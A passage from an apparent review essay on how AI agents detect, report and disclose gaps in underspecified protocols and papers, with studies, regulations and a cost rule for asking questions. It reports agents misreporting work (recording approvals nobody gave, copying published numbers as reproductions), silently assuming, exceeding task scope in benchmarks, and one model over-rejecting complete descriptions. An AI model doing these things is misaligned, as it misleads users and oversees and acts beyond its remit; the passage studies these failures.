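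*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks laboratory protocols for problems before turning them into a mixture of robot code and instructions for people. A screening agent marks suspicious passages and proposes the smallest change that would fix each problem. A validation step then compares the new version with the original to confirm that the change solves the problem and leaves sound content alone. If validation fails, the agent tries again with the feedback. After 12 failed rounds, the system declares the protocol unresolved and generates no robot code from it.

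For each accepted change, the system records the problem, the evidence and the correction, so that a scientist can trace the final protocol back to the original. It may fill in a missing detail only if the available evidence supports the choice, and otherwise leaves it open for a person. If the system can't build a workable plan without the detail, planning stops. If it can, planning continues with the question attached. When the system later converts the protocol into a structured list of operations, it omits unknown numbers instead of inserting defaults, which avoids the problem with the pasta recipe.

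To test the checker, Li and colleagues made 2,000 faulty versions of validated biology protocols, 500 for each of four kinds of alteration. One kind replaces a clear instruction with a vague one, such as by changing a stated volume of buffer to "an appropriate amount". The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol without the checker with the best version of LabCompiler.

| Alteration | GPT-5.6 Sol: fault type identified | LabCompiler: fault type identified | LabCompiler: repair score (0–100) |
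|---|---|---|---|
| Step deleted | 79.6% | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Value or reagent replaced | 72.6% | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Steps made inconsistent | 48.4% | 66.8% | 72.4 |
| Instruction made ambiguous | 48.2% | 64.2% | 35.3 |

Ambiguous instructions were the hardest to identify and to repair. A vague phrase reads smoothly, while a deleted step often leaves a later step without something it needs. But knowing that a step is missing doesn't reveal what it was, which may be why the repair score for deleted steps is much lower than the identification rate.

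The loop accounts for only part of the gain. LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which identified 50.8% of the faults by itself, averaged over the four types. Adding the loop raised this to 66.9%, about two points above the best model working alone. The best version, which also had a memory of lessons from 400 practice protocols where it had compared its own repairs with the correct ones, reached 77.6%. The practice protocols contained the same four kinds of alteration as the test, so the system might have learned to recognise the test's style. However, the memory helped even more with natural faults. On 259 faulty protocols that student teams had written for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, it raised the share of faults identified from 54.4% to 76.8%.

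Every protocol in both sets had a fault, so these figures don't measure how often the checker would flag a sound protocol. Such false alarms are a practical concern because GPT-5.6 Sol often rejected complete descriptions in Ma and colleagues' test.

A different problem with the repair score is that it rewards filling the gap. Two language models compared each repaired protocol with a reference version. A repair scored 2 if it fully resolved the fault consistently with the reference, 1 if it was partly right, and 0 if the fault remained or the repair introduced a serious error. Suppose the original protocol called for 500 µL of buffer and the altered one calls for "an appropriate amount". A system that guesses 500 µL scores 2. A system that finds no evidence for any amount and leaves the choice to the scientist scores 0, because the fault remains. Yet LabCompiler's rules require it to leave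 the choice open, so its low score on ambiguous instructions may include some cases where it did the right thing. The memory could also push it towards guessing, since the lessons come from comparing repairs with a completed reference.

### Simulation and rule checks

Before a robot moves, software can check the planned steps for any that are impossible. Some checks need only a list of the equipment. Mehr and colleagues' software compares an XDL procedure with a description of the robot and reports any module that is missing or doesn't meet the requirements. Other checks have to follow the state of the experiment from step to step. Shi and colleagues give the example of adding 35 mL of water to a 50 mL flask and then another 25 mL. Either amount would fit on its own, but together they overflow the flask. Their translator tracks the contents of each container to catch such errors.

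A simulation of this kind can narrow the possible values for a missing detail. If the text doesn't specify the flask size, the simulation rules out anything under 60 mL, but 100 mL and 250 mL both pass. That difference hardly matters, but a similar uncertainty about mixing speed might, and there a simulation helps no more than the range checks in EOS. Safety rules also depend on context. Heating a mixture to 70 °C may be harmless or may destroy an ingredient, so the check must account for what is in the mixture.

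Results from Li and colleagues suggest that code can stay within a device's limits and still fall well short of the intended experiment. LabCompiler assigns each operation to a suitable device, or to a person if no device will do, and checks the resulting code against each device's limits, using a simulator if one exists. Its code passed for 63.3% of the groups of operations that experts had marked for automation. Language models separately judged how well the code carried out the intended experiment, based on its actions, experimental conditions and logic, and gave it an average of 53.8 out of 100. Claude Opus 5, used directly, scored lower on both measures, at 50.4% and 46.4. The evaluation did not include real experiments, which would have tested choices that a simulator can't.

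Software has similar checks. A test can confirm that the review classifier's F1 lies between 0 and 1, but both 0.67 and 0.87 would pass. A check is more useful when it compares an intermediate result with a number from the text. If the review paper gave the number of reviews left after filtering, an agent could see at once that its five-word cutoff had removed too many. Wang and colleagues' agents had such a number, the published star count. They could tell from it that something was wrong with their selection, but not which rule the astronomers had used.

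## Ways to respond to a gap

An agent that finds a gap can respond in seven ways. These responses differ in whether the agent waits for an answer before taking the step that depends on the gap, and whether the person relying on the work learns that the procedure left a choice open.

| Response | Does the dependent step wait? | Does the person learn of the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Look the answer up | Until the search ends | Only if the agent cites what it found |
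| Stop and ask | Yes, and so does all other work | Yes, before the step |
| Ask and continue elsewhere | Yes, but other work goes on | Yes, before the step |
| Proceed on a stated assumption | No | Yes, usually with the results |
| Run several versions and report the spread | No | Yes, with the results |
| Decline | The agent never takes the step | Yes |
| Assume silently | No | No |

### Looking up the answer or asking for it

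The agent can look for an answer in the material it can reach, such as the rest of the paper, the works the paper cites and any released code. The invented review paper gives 10 epochs in its method section and 5 elsewhere. If the researchers released a configuration file with the line "epochs: 10", that would favour the method section. The agent should still cite the file, because the researchers may have changed it after they ran the published experiment. A library's default setting is much weaker evidence because it only shows what is common, so an agent that relies on it is making an assumption about what these researchers did.

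If the agent stops and asks, it does no more work until someone replies. Some software also stops when an instruction is missing. The F1 function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, is set up for two categories by default. If a program calls it on three categories without specifying how to combine the scores, the function stops with an error message that lists the options. The error only helps if the agent passes the question on. The agent can instead choose one of the options, such as "macro", and run the program again.

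The agent also has to decide whom to ask. Only the paper's authors know which cutoff they used for "very short" reviews. The person who assigned the job can choose a cutoff and authorise the agent to use it, but that cutoff may differ from the original experiment's. A report that lists the cutoff as "confirmed" should therefore name the person who confirmed it.

An agent can do more while it waits for an answer if the gap affects only later steps. The F1 question affects only the last step, so the agent can still prepare the data and train the classifier. The cutoff determines which reviews the classifier learns from, so training has to wait, though the agent can download the data and write the scoring code. It makes sense to ask about the cutoff first.

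### Going ahead without an answer

An agent that states an assumption makes the choice itself and records it where the person will see it, such as in a note beside the F1 score. A comment in the code counts only if the person is going to read the code.

Running several versions can take little extra compute. The agent can calculate F1 in three ways from the same predictions and report 0.67, 0.85 and 0.87. It can also cover both epoch counts in one run by training for 10 epochs and saving a copy of the classifier after the fifth, as long as the training schedule doesn't depend on the total number of epochs. Cutoffs of 3, 5, 10 and 20 words each need a separate training run. With two epoch counts and three kinds of F1, those four runs produce 24 scores.

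The agent then has to report the whole range, as Wang and colleagues did with their 12 analyses of old stars in the Milky Way, and not only the score closest to the published 0.87. The range still covers only the versions the agent thought to try.

Laboratory work leaves less room for trial and error. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a November review by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), divides operations into those a robot can safely repeat, those it can compensate for by discarding the sample and making another, and those that irreversibly use up the sample. An agent could compare several ways of taking an instrument reading on the same sample, but comparing four heating temperatures takes four samples.

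An agent declines when it hands back all or part of the job undone and explains why. Unlike an agent that has stopped to ask, it isn't waiting for a reply. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the published F1 of 0.87 is reproducible, and nobody can find out which version of F1 the paper used. The agent can hand over its three scores and decline to give a verdict.

An agent that assumes silently may run the same code as one that states its assumption, and differ only in leaving the assumption out of its report.

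An agent may need several of these responses in a single job. For the review classifier, it might look for the epoch count in the released code, ask about the cutoff, calculate all three F1 scores, and set the seed to 0, noting that choice.

### What a gap report contains

A useful gap report says where the gap is in the text, which choices the text allows, what effect the choice is likely to have, which default the AI proposes, and what would settle the question. A report on the cutoff could read as follows:

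> **No cutoff for "very short" reviews (method section, data preparation)**
>
> The paper, its appendix and the works it cites give no minimum length for reviews. Any cutoff from about 3 to 20 words would fit the text. In the downloaded data, a 3-word cutoff removes 2% of the reviews and a 20-word cutoff removes 31%, so the choice could easily change the F1 by more than the paper's claimed lead of 0.05. The proposed default is to drop reviews of fewer than five words. The original filtering script would show the actual cutoff, and the number of reviews left after filtering would narrow the range. Training will start with the default at 3 p.m. unless someone replies.

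The location lets the researcher check whether the agent overlooked something, and the range and default let them answer with a single number. The agent estimated the effect by counting reviews, which takes seconds and doesn't require training a model. Its estimate of the change in F1 is only a guess, but it gives the researcher a reason to read on.

If the agent states a default and a deadline, a busy researcher can agree by doing nothing, but silence may also mean that nobody read the message. If the deadline passes without a reply, the final report should list the cutoff as an assumption, not as an approved choice. Otherwise the agent would repeat an error that Shafique and colleagues saw, in which agents recorded approvals that nobody had given.

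The last element, what would settle the question, matters because a vague question is likely to get a vague answer. If asked how they filtered short reviews, an author might reply "by length". In IdeaAmbig, Ma and colleagues require a description of the information sought for each question and for each instruction to inspect something, such as a configuration file or an experiment log.

A gap report helps while a choice is still open, but someone who reads the work a year later needs a record of what the agent chose. Xu and colleagues give the example of the instruction "add the reagent and heat gently", which leaves open the reagent's identity, its amount and the safety limits, among other things. They argue that fluent code can't resolve these points because the answers depend on chemistry, not language. They want any program that turns a protocol into machine commands to output the protocol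 along with the values it settled on, the alternatives it rejected, the conditions that must hold before each step, the safety authorisation, and any errors it met.

For "heat gently", such a record might show that the program chose 40 °C and rejected 50 °C and 60 °C. If the reaction fails, the next chemist knows that the temperature was a choice and can see which other values looked reasonable. The program that turned a pasta recipe's "medium to high heat" into 325 °F kept no such record. Xu and colleagues also want an independent measurement of the actual conditions, since setting a heater to 40 °C doesn't guarantee that the flask's contents reach 40 °C.

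### Rules that people already work under

Other fields have long had rules for incomplete or unclear instructions. Laboratories that test the safety of new drugs follow Good Laboratory Practice. Under the US version, Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the study director must authorise every deviation from a standard operating procedure, and the laboratory must document it in the raw data. A change to the study's protocol needs a written reason, a date and the director's signature. A separate quality assurance unit checks that every deviation was authorised and documented.

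The international version, the OECD's *Principles of Good Laboratory Practice* (1997), treats planned and unplanned departures from the study plan differently. The director has to approve intended changes, and has to promptly acknowledge and explain unintended deviations.

GLP only partly covers gaps because it mostly governs departures from the protocol. A technician who picks a stirring speed because the protocol omits one hasn't departed from it. The US regulation prevents some gaps by listing what a protocol must contain, including each dose and how often the animals receive it. This works much like the required fields in XDL and misses the same kinds of gaps.

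The nuclear industry has a stricter rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014) lists the traits of a healthy safety culture, including that "individuals stop when faced with uncertain conditions." If a procedure is unclear, or if workers can't perform it as written, they stop work until someone resolves the issue. The document describes good practice and is not a regulation. Workers don't have to estimate whether the unclear point matters, so the rule doesn't rely on the judgement of someone who is already unsure. But it only helps when workers notice that they are unsure, so it wouldn't have helped the Glasgow physicists, who had no such doubt when they hung their sapphire crystal from a long thread.

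Under US contract law, the duty to raise a gap depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, so if the government's specifications have two reasonable readings, a contractor can normally rely on its own reading. Obvious ambiguities are an exception. In *Beacon Construction Co. v. United States* (1963), the Court of Claims held that a bidder who faces an obvious and significant omission or inconsistency must ask the government about it if it intends to "bridge the crevasse in his own favor." A bidder who doesn't ask loses the benefit of the usual rule and may have to do the extra work without extra pay.

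A bidder's duty to ask about an ambiguity depends on whether courts find that a reasonable contractor would have noticed it, even if the bidder didn't. If the ambiguity was hidden, the bidder had no duty to ask, and the government usually bears the cost. Once work begins, a standard clause in federal construction contracts also requires the contractor to promptly report any discrepancy in the drawings or specifications. A contractor who makes an adjustment without a written decision does so at its own risk and expense.

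The standard for the programming language C deliberately leaves some choices to the makers of compilers, the programs that translate C into machine instructions. For a large group of these choices, called implementation-defined behaviour, the makers must document what they chose, but the compiler doesn't have to stop when it reaches one. One example is shifting the binary digits of a negative number to the right. On a typical machine with 32-bit integers, shifting −5 by one place gives −3 if the compiler fills the empty place with a copy of the sign, and 2,147,483,645 if it fills it with a zero. The manual for GCC, a widely used compiler, specifies that it copies the sign.

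The C standard also has a category called unspecified behaviour, where compiler writers may choose without documenting their choice. One example is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. The standard identifies these silent choices in advance, and programmers know not to rely on them.

All four rules limit choices made without telling anyone, but they differ in whether work has to stop. The nuclear rule requires the worker to stop. The contract rule requires a question before the bid, when no work has begun and an answer is easy to get. The C standard requires only disclosure of the choice. GLP requires approval before a planned change and an explanation after an unplanned one. Part of the difference may come from whether there is someone to ask. A plant worker can call a supervisor, but a compiler writer can't ask every future programmer which behaviour they want.

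The rules also apply under different conditions. The nuclear rule applies only when the worker is in doubt, so an agent that was confidently wrong would not break it. That would excuse many of the missed gaps that Elfeki and colleagues recorded, because the GPT models they tested seldom realised that anything was missing. The contract rule would hold an agent responsible for a gap that a careful reader would have seen, such as the two epoch counts in the review paper, whether or not the agent noticed it. It would excuse the agent for missing a gap as well hidden as the stirring speed that differed between the Berkeley and Boston laboratories.

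### What AI developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both are relevant to gaps in procedures. OpenAI announced the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), under its section on the use of context, models should disclose an assumption or ask a question when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, instead of deciding silently. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks before sending a payment to changed bank details.

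The new version also covers ambiguous requests more generally. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as telling a model to cover all the plausible readings if it can, and to seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. For the review classifier, covering all the readings could mean reporting three F1 scores. The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which fairly describes a silent assumption about a user's intentions.

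The Model Spec doesn't require models to check every detail. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it expects an agent "to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects." The October version of the Spec keeps a principle on controlling and communicating side effects, but users can now override it.

It is less clear what a model should do in cases between these extremes. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are too obvious to teach a model to handle difficult cases. The bank-details example seems to have this problem, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and almost anyone would check them. The cutoff for "very short" reviews is harder. It is unclear but not sensitive, and a wrong guess wastes a few hours of computing. The guidance Cornelißen describes would let the model ask about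 the cutoff or state its assumption, but not choose silently.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on the model's judgement, favouring "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures." Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long autonomous task, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question while it keeps working, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Pausing is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. Claude should also be honest about what it did and didn't do, and it may report that it sees no way to do a task as specified.

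Neither company specifies how much a choice must affect the result before the model has to ask. Both documents describe intended behaviour, which a model may not follow in practice. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Cornelißen notes.

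## The argument for reporting gaps first, and the objections

How much a choice must matter before an agent should ask about it depends on why the agent should ask at all. The argument for reporting gaps before acting on them has five premises:

1. Material gaps are common in the procedures that people give to agents.
2. An agent can find a useful share of them before it starts.
3. Someone else can settle them better than the agent can.
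4. A wrong guess costs more than a question.
5. Someone will read the report and act on it.

The last three can be true of one gap in a paper and false of the next, so the argument can't justify asking about every gap. At best it shows which gaps are worth asking about.

### How often gaps change the result

The cancer experiments and many other studies show that gaps are common, but it is less clear how often they matter. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex recompute 72 published figures on immigration and support for social policy. Neither the original paper nor its supplement specified how to make four choices about the sample. One was how to treat the value 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in a survey question about household income. A program that took it literally would count people who gave no answer as extremely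 rich. The agents made the four choices differently from run to run, and the number of people in an analysis shifted by up to about 1,000.

Whether these gaps mattered depends on what the user wanted to know. Given only the description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% of the figures and Codex for 78%. With more detail about the statistical model, both exceeded 91%. But Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the figures exactly until it had the original code, and Codex matched 39% at best. A user could therefore have left these gaps to the agents only if they wanted to check the paper's conclusion rather than audit its numbers.

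Gaps also explain only some failures. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) examined why an agent had failed to reproduce 420 claims from 20 papers. It attributed 47 of the failures (11%) to an analysis that the original paper and its documentation didn't fully specify, and 48 to the agent's own errors. The first premise holds, but an agent that reported every gap would still get many results wrong for other reasons.

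### Gaps that appear only in use

The second premise looks weaker. Elfeki and colleagues showed that an agent that only reads a request finds few of the gaps it would find by working on the task. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) recommends automated reproduction as a way to find where a paper's methods are underspecified. If agents find gaps by doing the work, it seems they should start the task instead of trying to report gaps first.

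But the argument requires only that the agent find a gap before the step that depends on it. How much the agent loses by finding it later varies from gap to gap.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this loss. They gave agents 84 task descriptions with information removed, then supplied it at points ranging from 10% to 90% of the task's usual number of actions. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. The tool tasks took 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs took up to 121.

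| When the agent got the information | Tool tasks, goal missing | Tool tasks, data source missing | Code repair, goal missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal late was no better than never learning it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data sources stays useful until about halfway, but the 36% at that point is barely above the 33% for agents that never got it. In code repair, a late answer still helped a lot, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. Each column covers fewer than 30 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

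An agent should therefore ask about the purpose of the job at the start, because how it should handle every other gap depends on whether the researcher wants a faithful copy of the review classifier or just a good classifier. The cutoff for "very short" reviews can wait until the agent has downloaded the data and can count how many reviews each cutoff would remove. In a separate test with models from late 2025, agents tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked in 100 sessions.

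### Who can settle a gap

The problem with the third premise is that there may be nobody to ask. For about a third of the cancer experiments, the original researchers gave no help. The user may not know either, since people often give an agent a paper because they don't have time to study it themselves.

A user who doesn't know what the authors did can still say how close the copy has to be and whether it's worth writing to them. The "someone else" who settles a gap may also have done so already in writing, and an agent that can find the answer has no reason to ask anyone. The immigration researchers' archived code, for example, settled all four choices about the sample.

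Another objection, which holds for many gaps, is that the agent may know the field's conventions better than the user does. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 plausible requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice and explaining code, then left some of them out of the instructions. In 41% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements (71%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (23%), such as warning travellers about the weather. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones met more of the unstated requirements, so current models probably do better.

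The guesses were unstable, though. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write easily skimmed answers without being asked. A default that can change with an update is weak evidence of a convention. Where a real convention exists, a wrong guess is less likely, which is a good reason for the AI to ask less often.

Evidence from psychology poses a harder challenge. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and Baranski, 2020) retested ten findings that an earlier project had mostly failed to replicate. The original authors had reservations about that project's methods, so new teams revised the protocols to follow expert advice and ran both versions. Consulting the experts made almost no difference to the results. The median effect, as a correlation, was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

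This is evidence against expecting an author's answer to make a failed replication succeed. It doesn't show that authors can't say what they did, because if an effect is close to zero, every version of the protocol will produce a result close to zero. The consultation was still useful because it made a badly designed protocol a less likely explanation for the failure. The Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* concludes that if the original findings are replicable, nobody yet understands the conditions needed to replicate them.

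### When a question is worth its cost

The fourth premise is false as a general claim, because some wrong guesses do almost no harm. For each gap, the agent has to compare the harm of a wrong guess with the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea from decision theory that a question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs that burden.

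For a single gap, the comparison needs four numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *q* the chance of getting a useful answer, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent goes ahead without asking, it expects to lose *pL*. If it asks, it pays *c*, and with probability 1 − *q* it gets no useful answer and has to guess anyway. Its expected cost is then *c* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. Asking is cheaper when

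*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the agent's cutoff has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a wrong cutoff would waste 40 hours of work. Asking takes 2 hours in all and has a 70% chance of getting a useful answer. Asking then saves an expected 0.7 × 0.2 × 40 = 5.6 hours, which is more than 2, so the agent should ask. If a wrong cutoff would waste only one hour, asking saves an expected eight minutes or so, and the agent should go ahead without asking.

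With 40 hours at stake, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 7%, so even an agent that is 90% sure should ask. If only one hour is at stake, asking is never worthwhile, however unsure the agent is. A fixed rule such as "ask if less than 80% sure" therefore works badly. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of how people decide whether to ask for clarification, makes the same point about human conversation, where uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that an answer has no positive value as information if it would not change what the agent believes, may do or would choose, which is the case for immaterial gaps.

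Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the value of each possible question before asking it. In one test, the models had to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's disease, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, this method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Across all the tests, it needed no tuning and matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

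The rule depends heavily on the agent's estimate of *p*. If the real chance of error is 20% but the agent puts it at 2%, it calculates an expected saving of 0.56 hours and goes ahead. Its estimate is effectively zero for any gap it hasn't noticed. The rule also assumes that a useful answer is correct and arrives in time to prevent the whole loss.

### What questions gain

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from each question they ask. It removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could normally do, making 285 incomplete versions. It then ran agents on each version to see whether the missing information mattered. A gap counted as benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway.

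When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask a simulated user for missing details, the share of 100 tool tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 39% to 71%. GPT-5.2 made the same 32-point gain, from 42% to 74%, but asked more than twice as many questions. Asking less wasn't always better. On code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude asked in 11% and didn't improve, though it started higher, at 79%.

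Pu and colleagues also changed what Claude was told about the user. When the instructions described a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, Claude asked 124 questions, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When they described a supervisor waiting beside it to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124. A sentence about the user's time can evidently change how much an agent asks, and the questions it drops tend to be less useful.

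These gains are probably larger than a working agent would get. The simulated user knew the answer to every gap and replied at once, whereas *q* is lower in practice. Pu and colleagues also chose many of the gaps because agents consistently failed without the missing information.

### What questions cost

The construction industry gives some idea of how much time and money it takes for people to answer each other's questions. A contractor who finds a problem in the drawings sends the designer a formal request for information. Suprenant (2020) reports on a study of 1,362 projects, which averaged about 800 requests each. Reviewing and answering one took about 8 hours and cost $1,080. Construction Junkie's *The Cost of RFIs and Best Practices for Construction Professionals*, which summarises the same study, adds that replies took just under ten days on average and that 22% of requests got none.

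If asking took 8 hours instead of 2, the agent in the earlier example should no longer ask. With the same *p* and *q*, asking would be worthwhile only if a wrong guess wasted more than 57 hours. An agent's question should usually take much less time than a formal request, especially if the user can answer by choosing from a short list.

However, one person may supervise several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled a user who answers one question at a time and is available only now and then. If the user is available half the time and two agents are stuck, the second waits two extra periods on average while the first gets its answer. That delay counts against asking the first question, though the agent asking it may not know that another agent is waiting.

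The best order for answering also depends on which other questions are waiting. In one of their examples, an agent with an urgent question has a 75% chance of finding the answer in existing records, and an agent with a less urgent question has a 10% chance. If only these two questions are waiting, the user should answer the urgent one first. If a third question arrives that only the user can answer, the user should start with the less urgent of the first two, because the agent with the urgent question will probably find the answer itself, leaving the user free for the third.

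In their model, an agent with nothing else to do should often search before asking, since it may not need to ask. An agent with other work should often ask immediately and keep working, because it loses little time by waiting. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents know their chances of finding one, so its general conclusions are more useful than its exact numbers.

### Cheap work as its own test

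For much computer work, trying something takes less time and effort than asking about it. An agent can train the review classifier with one cutoff, look at the result and try another. If *L* is only the time and compute needed for another run, the agent should go ahead under the rule too.

But carrying out a step tests a guess only if someone would notice a wrong guess, and being able to undo the step helps only in that case. Suppose a wrong cutoff wastes one hour if the agent notices and reruns the training, and 40 hours if nobody notices and the researcher spends a week on a false conclusion. If the agent would notice half the time, the average loss from a wrong cutoff is 20.5 hours. With the same *p* and *q* as before, asking saves 2.9 hours, which is still more time than asking takes. If the agent would notice 90% of the time, the average loss falls to 4.9 hours and asking saves only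 0.7. A published count of the reviews left after filtering could raise the agent's chance of noticing from 50% to 90%.

Agents don't reliably become more careful when more is at stake. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine jobs in operating software and computer infrastructure. Each job has 32 versions, which vary in how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the thing to change, and how far the effects of a mistake could spread. The agents worked in isolated test environments without asking permission for each step.

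Across five combinations of model and supporting software, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 27–46% of all runs. Among runs in which they acted, the range was 56–68%. Vague targets led to the most errors. When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the agents' actions stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when it was vaguest. The agents were about as likely to act when the effects of a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when they were contained (65.5%).

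The agents responded somewhat to the rule's *p* but hardly at all to its *L*. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so stronger ones may do better. The vaguest instructions gave an agent little basis for a good guess, and Ji and colleagues accepted only one correct action per job. But an agent could always have asked. DeepSeek-v4 did so in under 2% of runs, while Haiku asked in 38% or 45%, depending on the software around it.

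### Ten safe guesses

An agent that applies the rule to one gap at a time can still produce a bad result. Suppose a result depends on ten independent guesses, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%.

Suppose a procedure has ten gaps, and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong on each. One or more wrong guesses would waste 10 hours, while asking a question takes 2 hours and has a 70% chance of getting an answer. If the agent considers each gap separately, asking saves an expected 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 hours, which is less than the 2 hours it takes. The agent therefore guesses all ten times and will probably be wrong at least once. Getting an answer to just one question would raise the chance of a correct result only from 35% to 39%. But if a single message with all ten questions takes the user 4 hours to deal with and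 has a 70% chance of getting all the answers, it saves an expected 0.7 × 0.65 × 10 = 4.6 hours, so it is worth sending.

An agent should therefore keep a list of its guesses and reconsider the whole list before an expensive step. The 35% is only an illustration. An agent that learned from the same code as a paper's authors may get most of its guesses right together, and some wrong guesses won't spoil the result.

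### Whether anyone reads the questions

The fifth premise becomes less likely to hold with every question an agent asks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests from the company's coding agent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

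The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a yes-or-no request is easier to approve without thinking than a question about which cutoff to use. Still, the effect on the rule could be large. In the example with 40 hours at stake, suppose a stream of trivial questions has lowered the chance of a useful answer from 70% to 20%. Asking then saves 0.2 × 0.2 × 40 = 1.6 hours, less than the 2 hours it takes, so an important question is no longer worth asking.

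The best reply is to ask fewer questions and group them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that people read a message when it contains a real decision, although plans may just give them more to disagree with. A short plan that includes the three most important gaps is more likely to be read than twenty interruptions. If no one answers, the agent can still state its assumption, or decline to take a step that would do serious damage if it were wrong.

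### Filling gaps as part of the skill

A researcher who gives an agent a paper to reproduce relies partly on its judgement, just as someone who hires an experienced programmer expects them to choose a sensible batch size without asking. The readiness test from Ma and colleagues also leaves such details to the implementer.

The rule allows for this, because skill lowers *p*. A better agent makes fewer wrong guesses, so it should ask fewer questions. But an agent can't work out from skill alone whether a paper's authors dropped reviews of fewer than five words or fewer than eight. Part of an expert's skill is recognising which missing facts they can't work out. The objection also applies only to interruptions, since an expert who fills a gap without asking can still write down what they chose.

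### Why disclosure is a separate duty

Asking takes the user's time and may delay the work, so the benefit has to justify it. Disclosure takes a line or two of text and doesn't make anyone wait. The reason to disclose also differs from the reason to ask, because it concerns what the agent tells people about its results.

Suppose an agent reports, "I reproduced the paper's method and got an F1 of 0.67." A reader will take this as a result of the published method. If the agent itself chose the cutoff and the type of F1, the score depends on both the method and those choices, and the reader can't separate their effects. The report is misleading even if nobody could have answered a question about the choices, because the agent could still have mentioned them.

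The agent should disclose a guess even when it is correct. If it silently picks the original cutoff and matches the reported F1, the reader will conclude that the paper contains everything needed to repeat the work. The next person who tries may choose a different cutoff, fail, and have no reason to suspect the cutoff.

Handing over the code doesn't fully solve this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an agent that only wrote plausible code can leave the same files as one that reproduced a result. Code was released for 83% of the surveyed systems, but random seeds and run records were released for only 38%. An outsider would need those seeds and records to trace a reported number back to the run that produced it.

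Undisclosed choices can also reverse a conclusion. In the study of immigration and social policy, Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code analyse the data 20 times with a neutral prompt, and 10% of its verdicts supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. When they prompted it to look for supporting results, 90% did. Its estimates were essentially the same. The main difference was that the agent left out the rule for deciding which pattern of estimates counts as support. A reader who knew that the agent had used no such rule would have had good reason to doubt the verdict.

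An agent can even fill a gap with the answer it was supposed to check. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code and Codex flagged all ten when they worked without the original paper they were trying to reproduce. When they also had that paper, Claude Code flagged only 63% and Codex 90%, because they tended to copy the published number instead. Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, but a copied number looks exactly like a perfect reproduction, and reporting it as one is inexcusable however much time a question would have taken.

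### Long lists of assumptions

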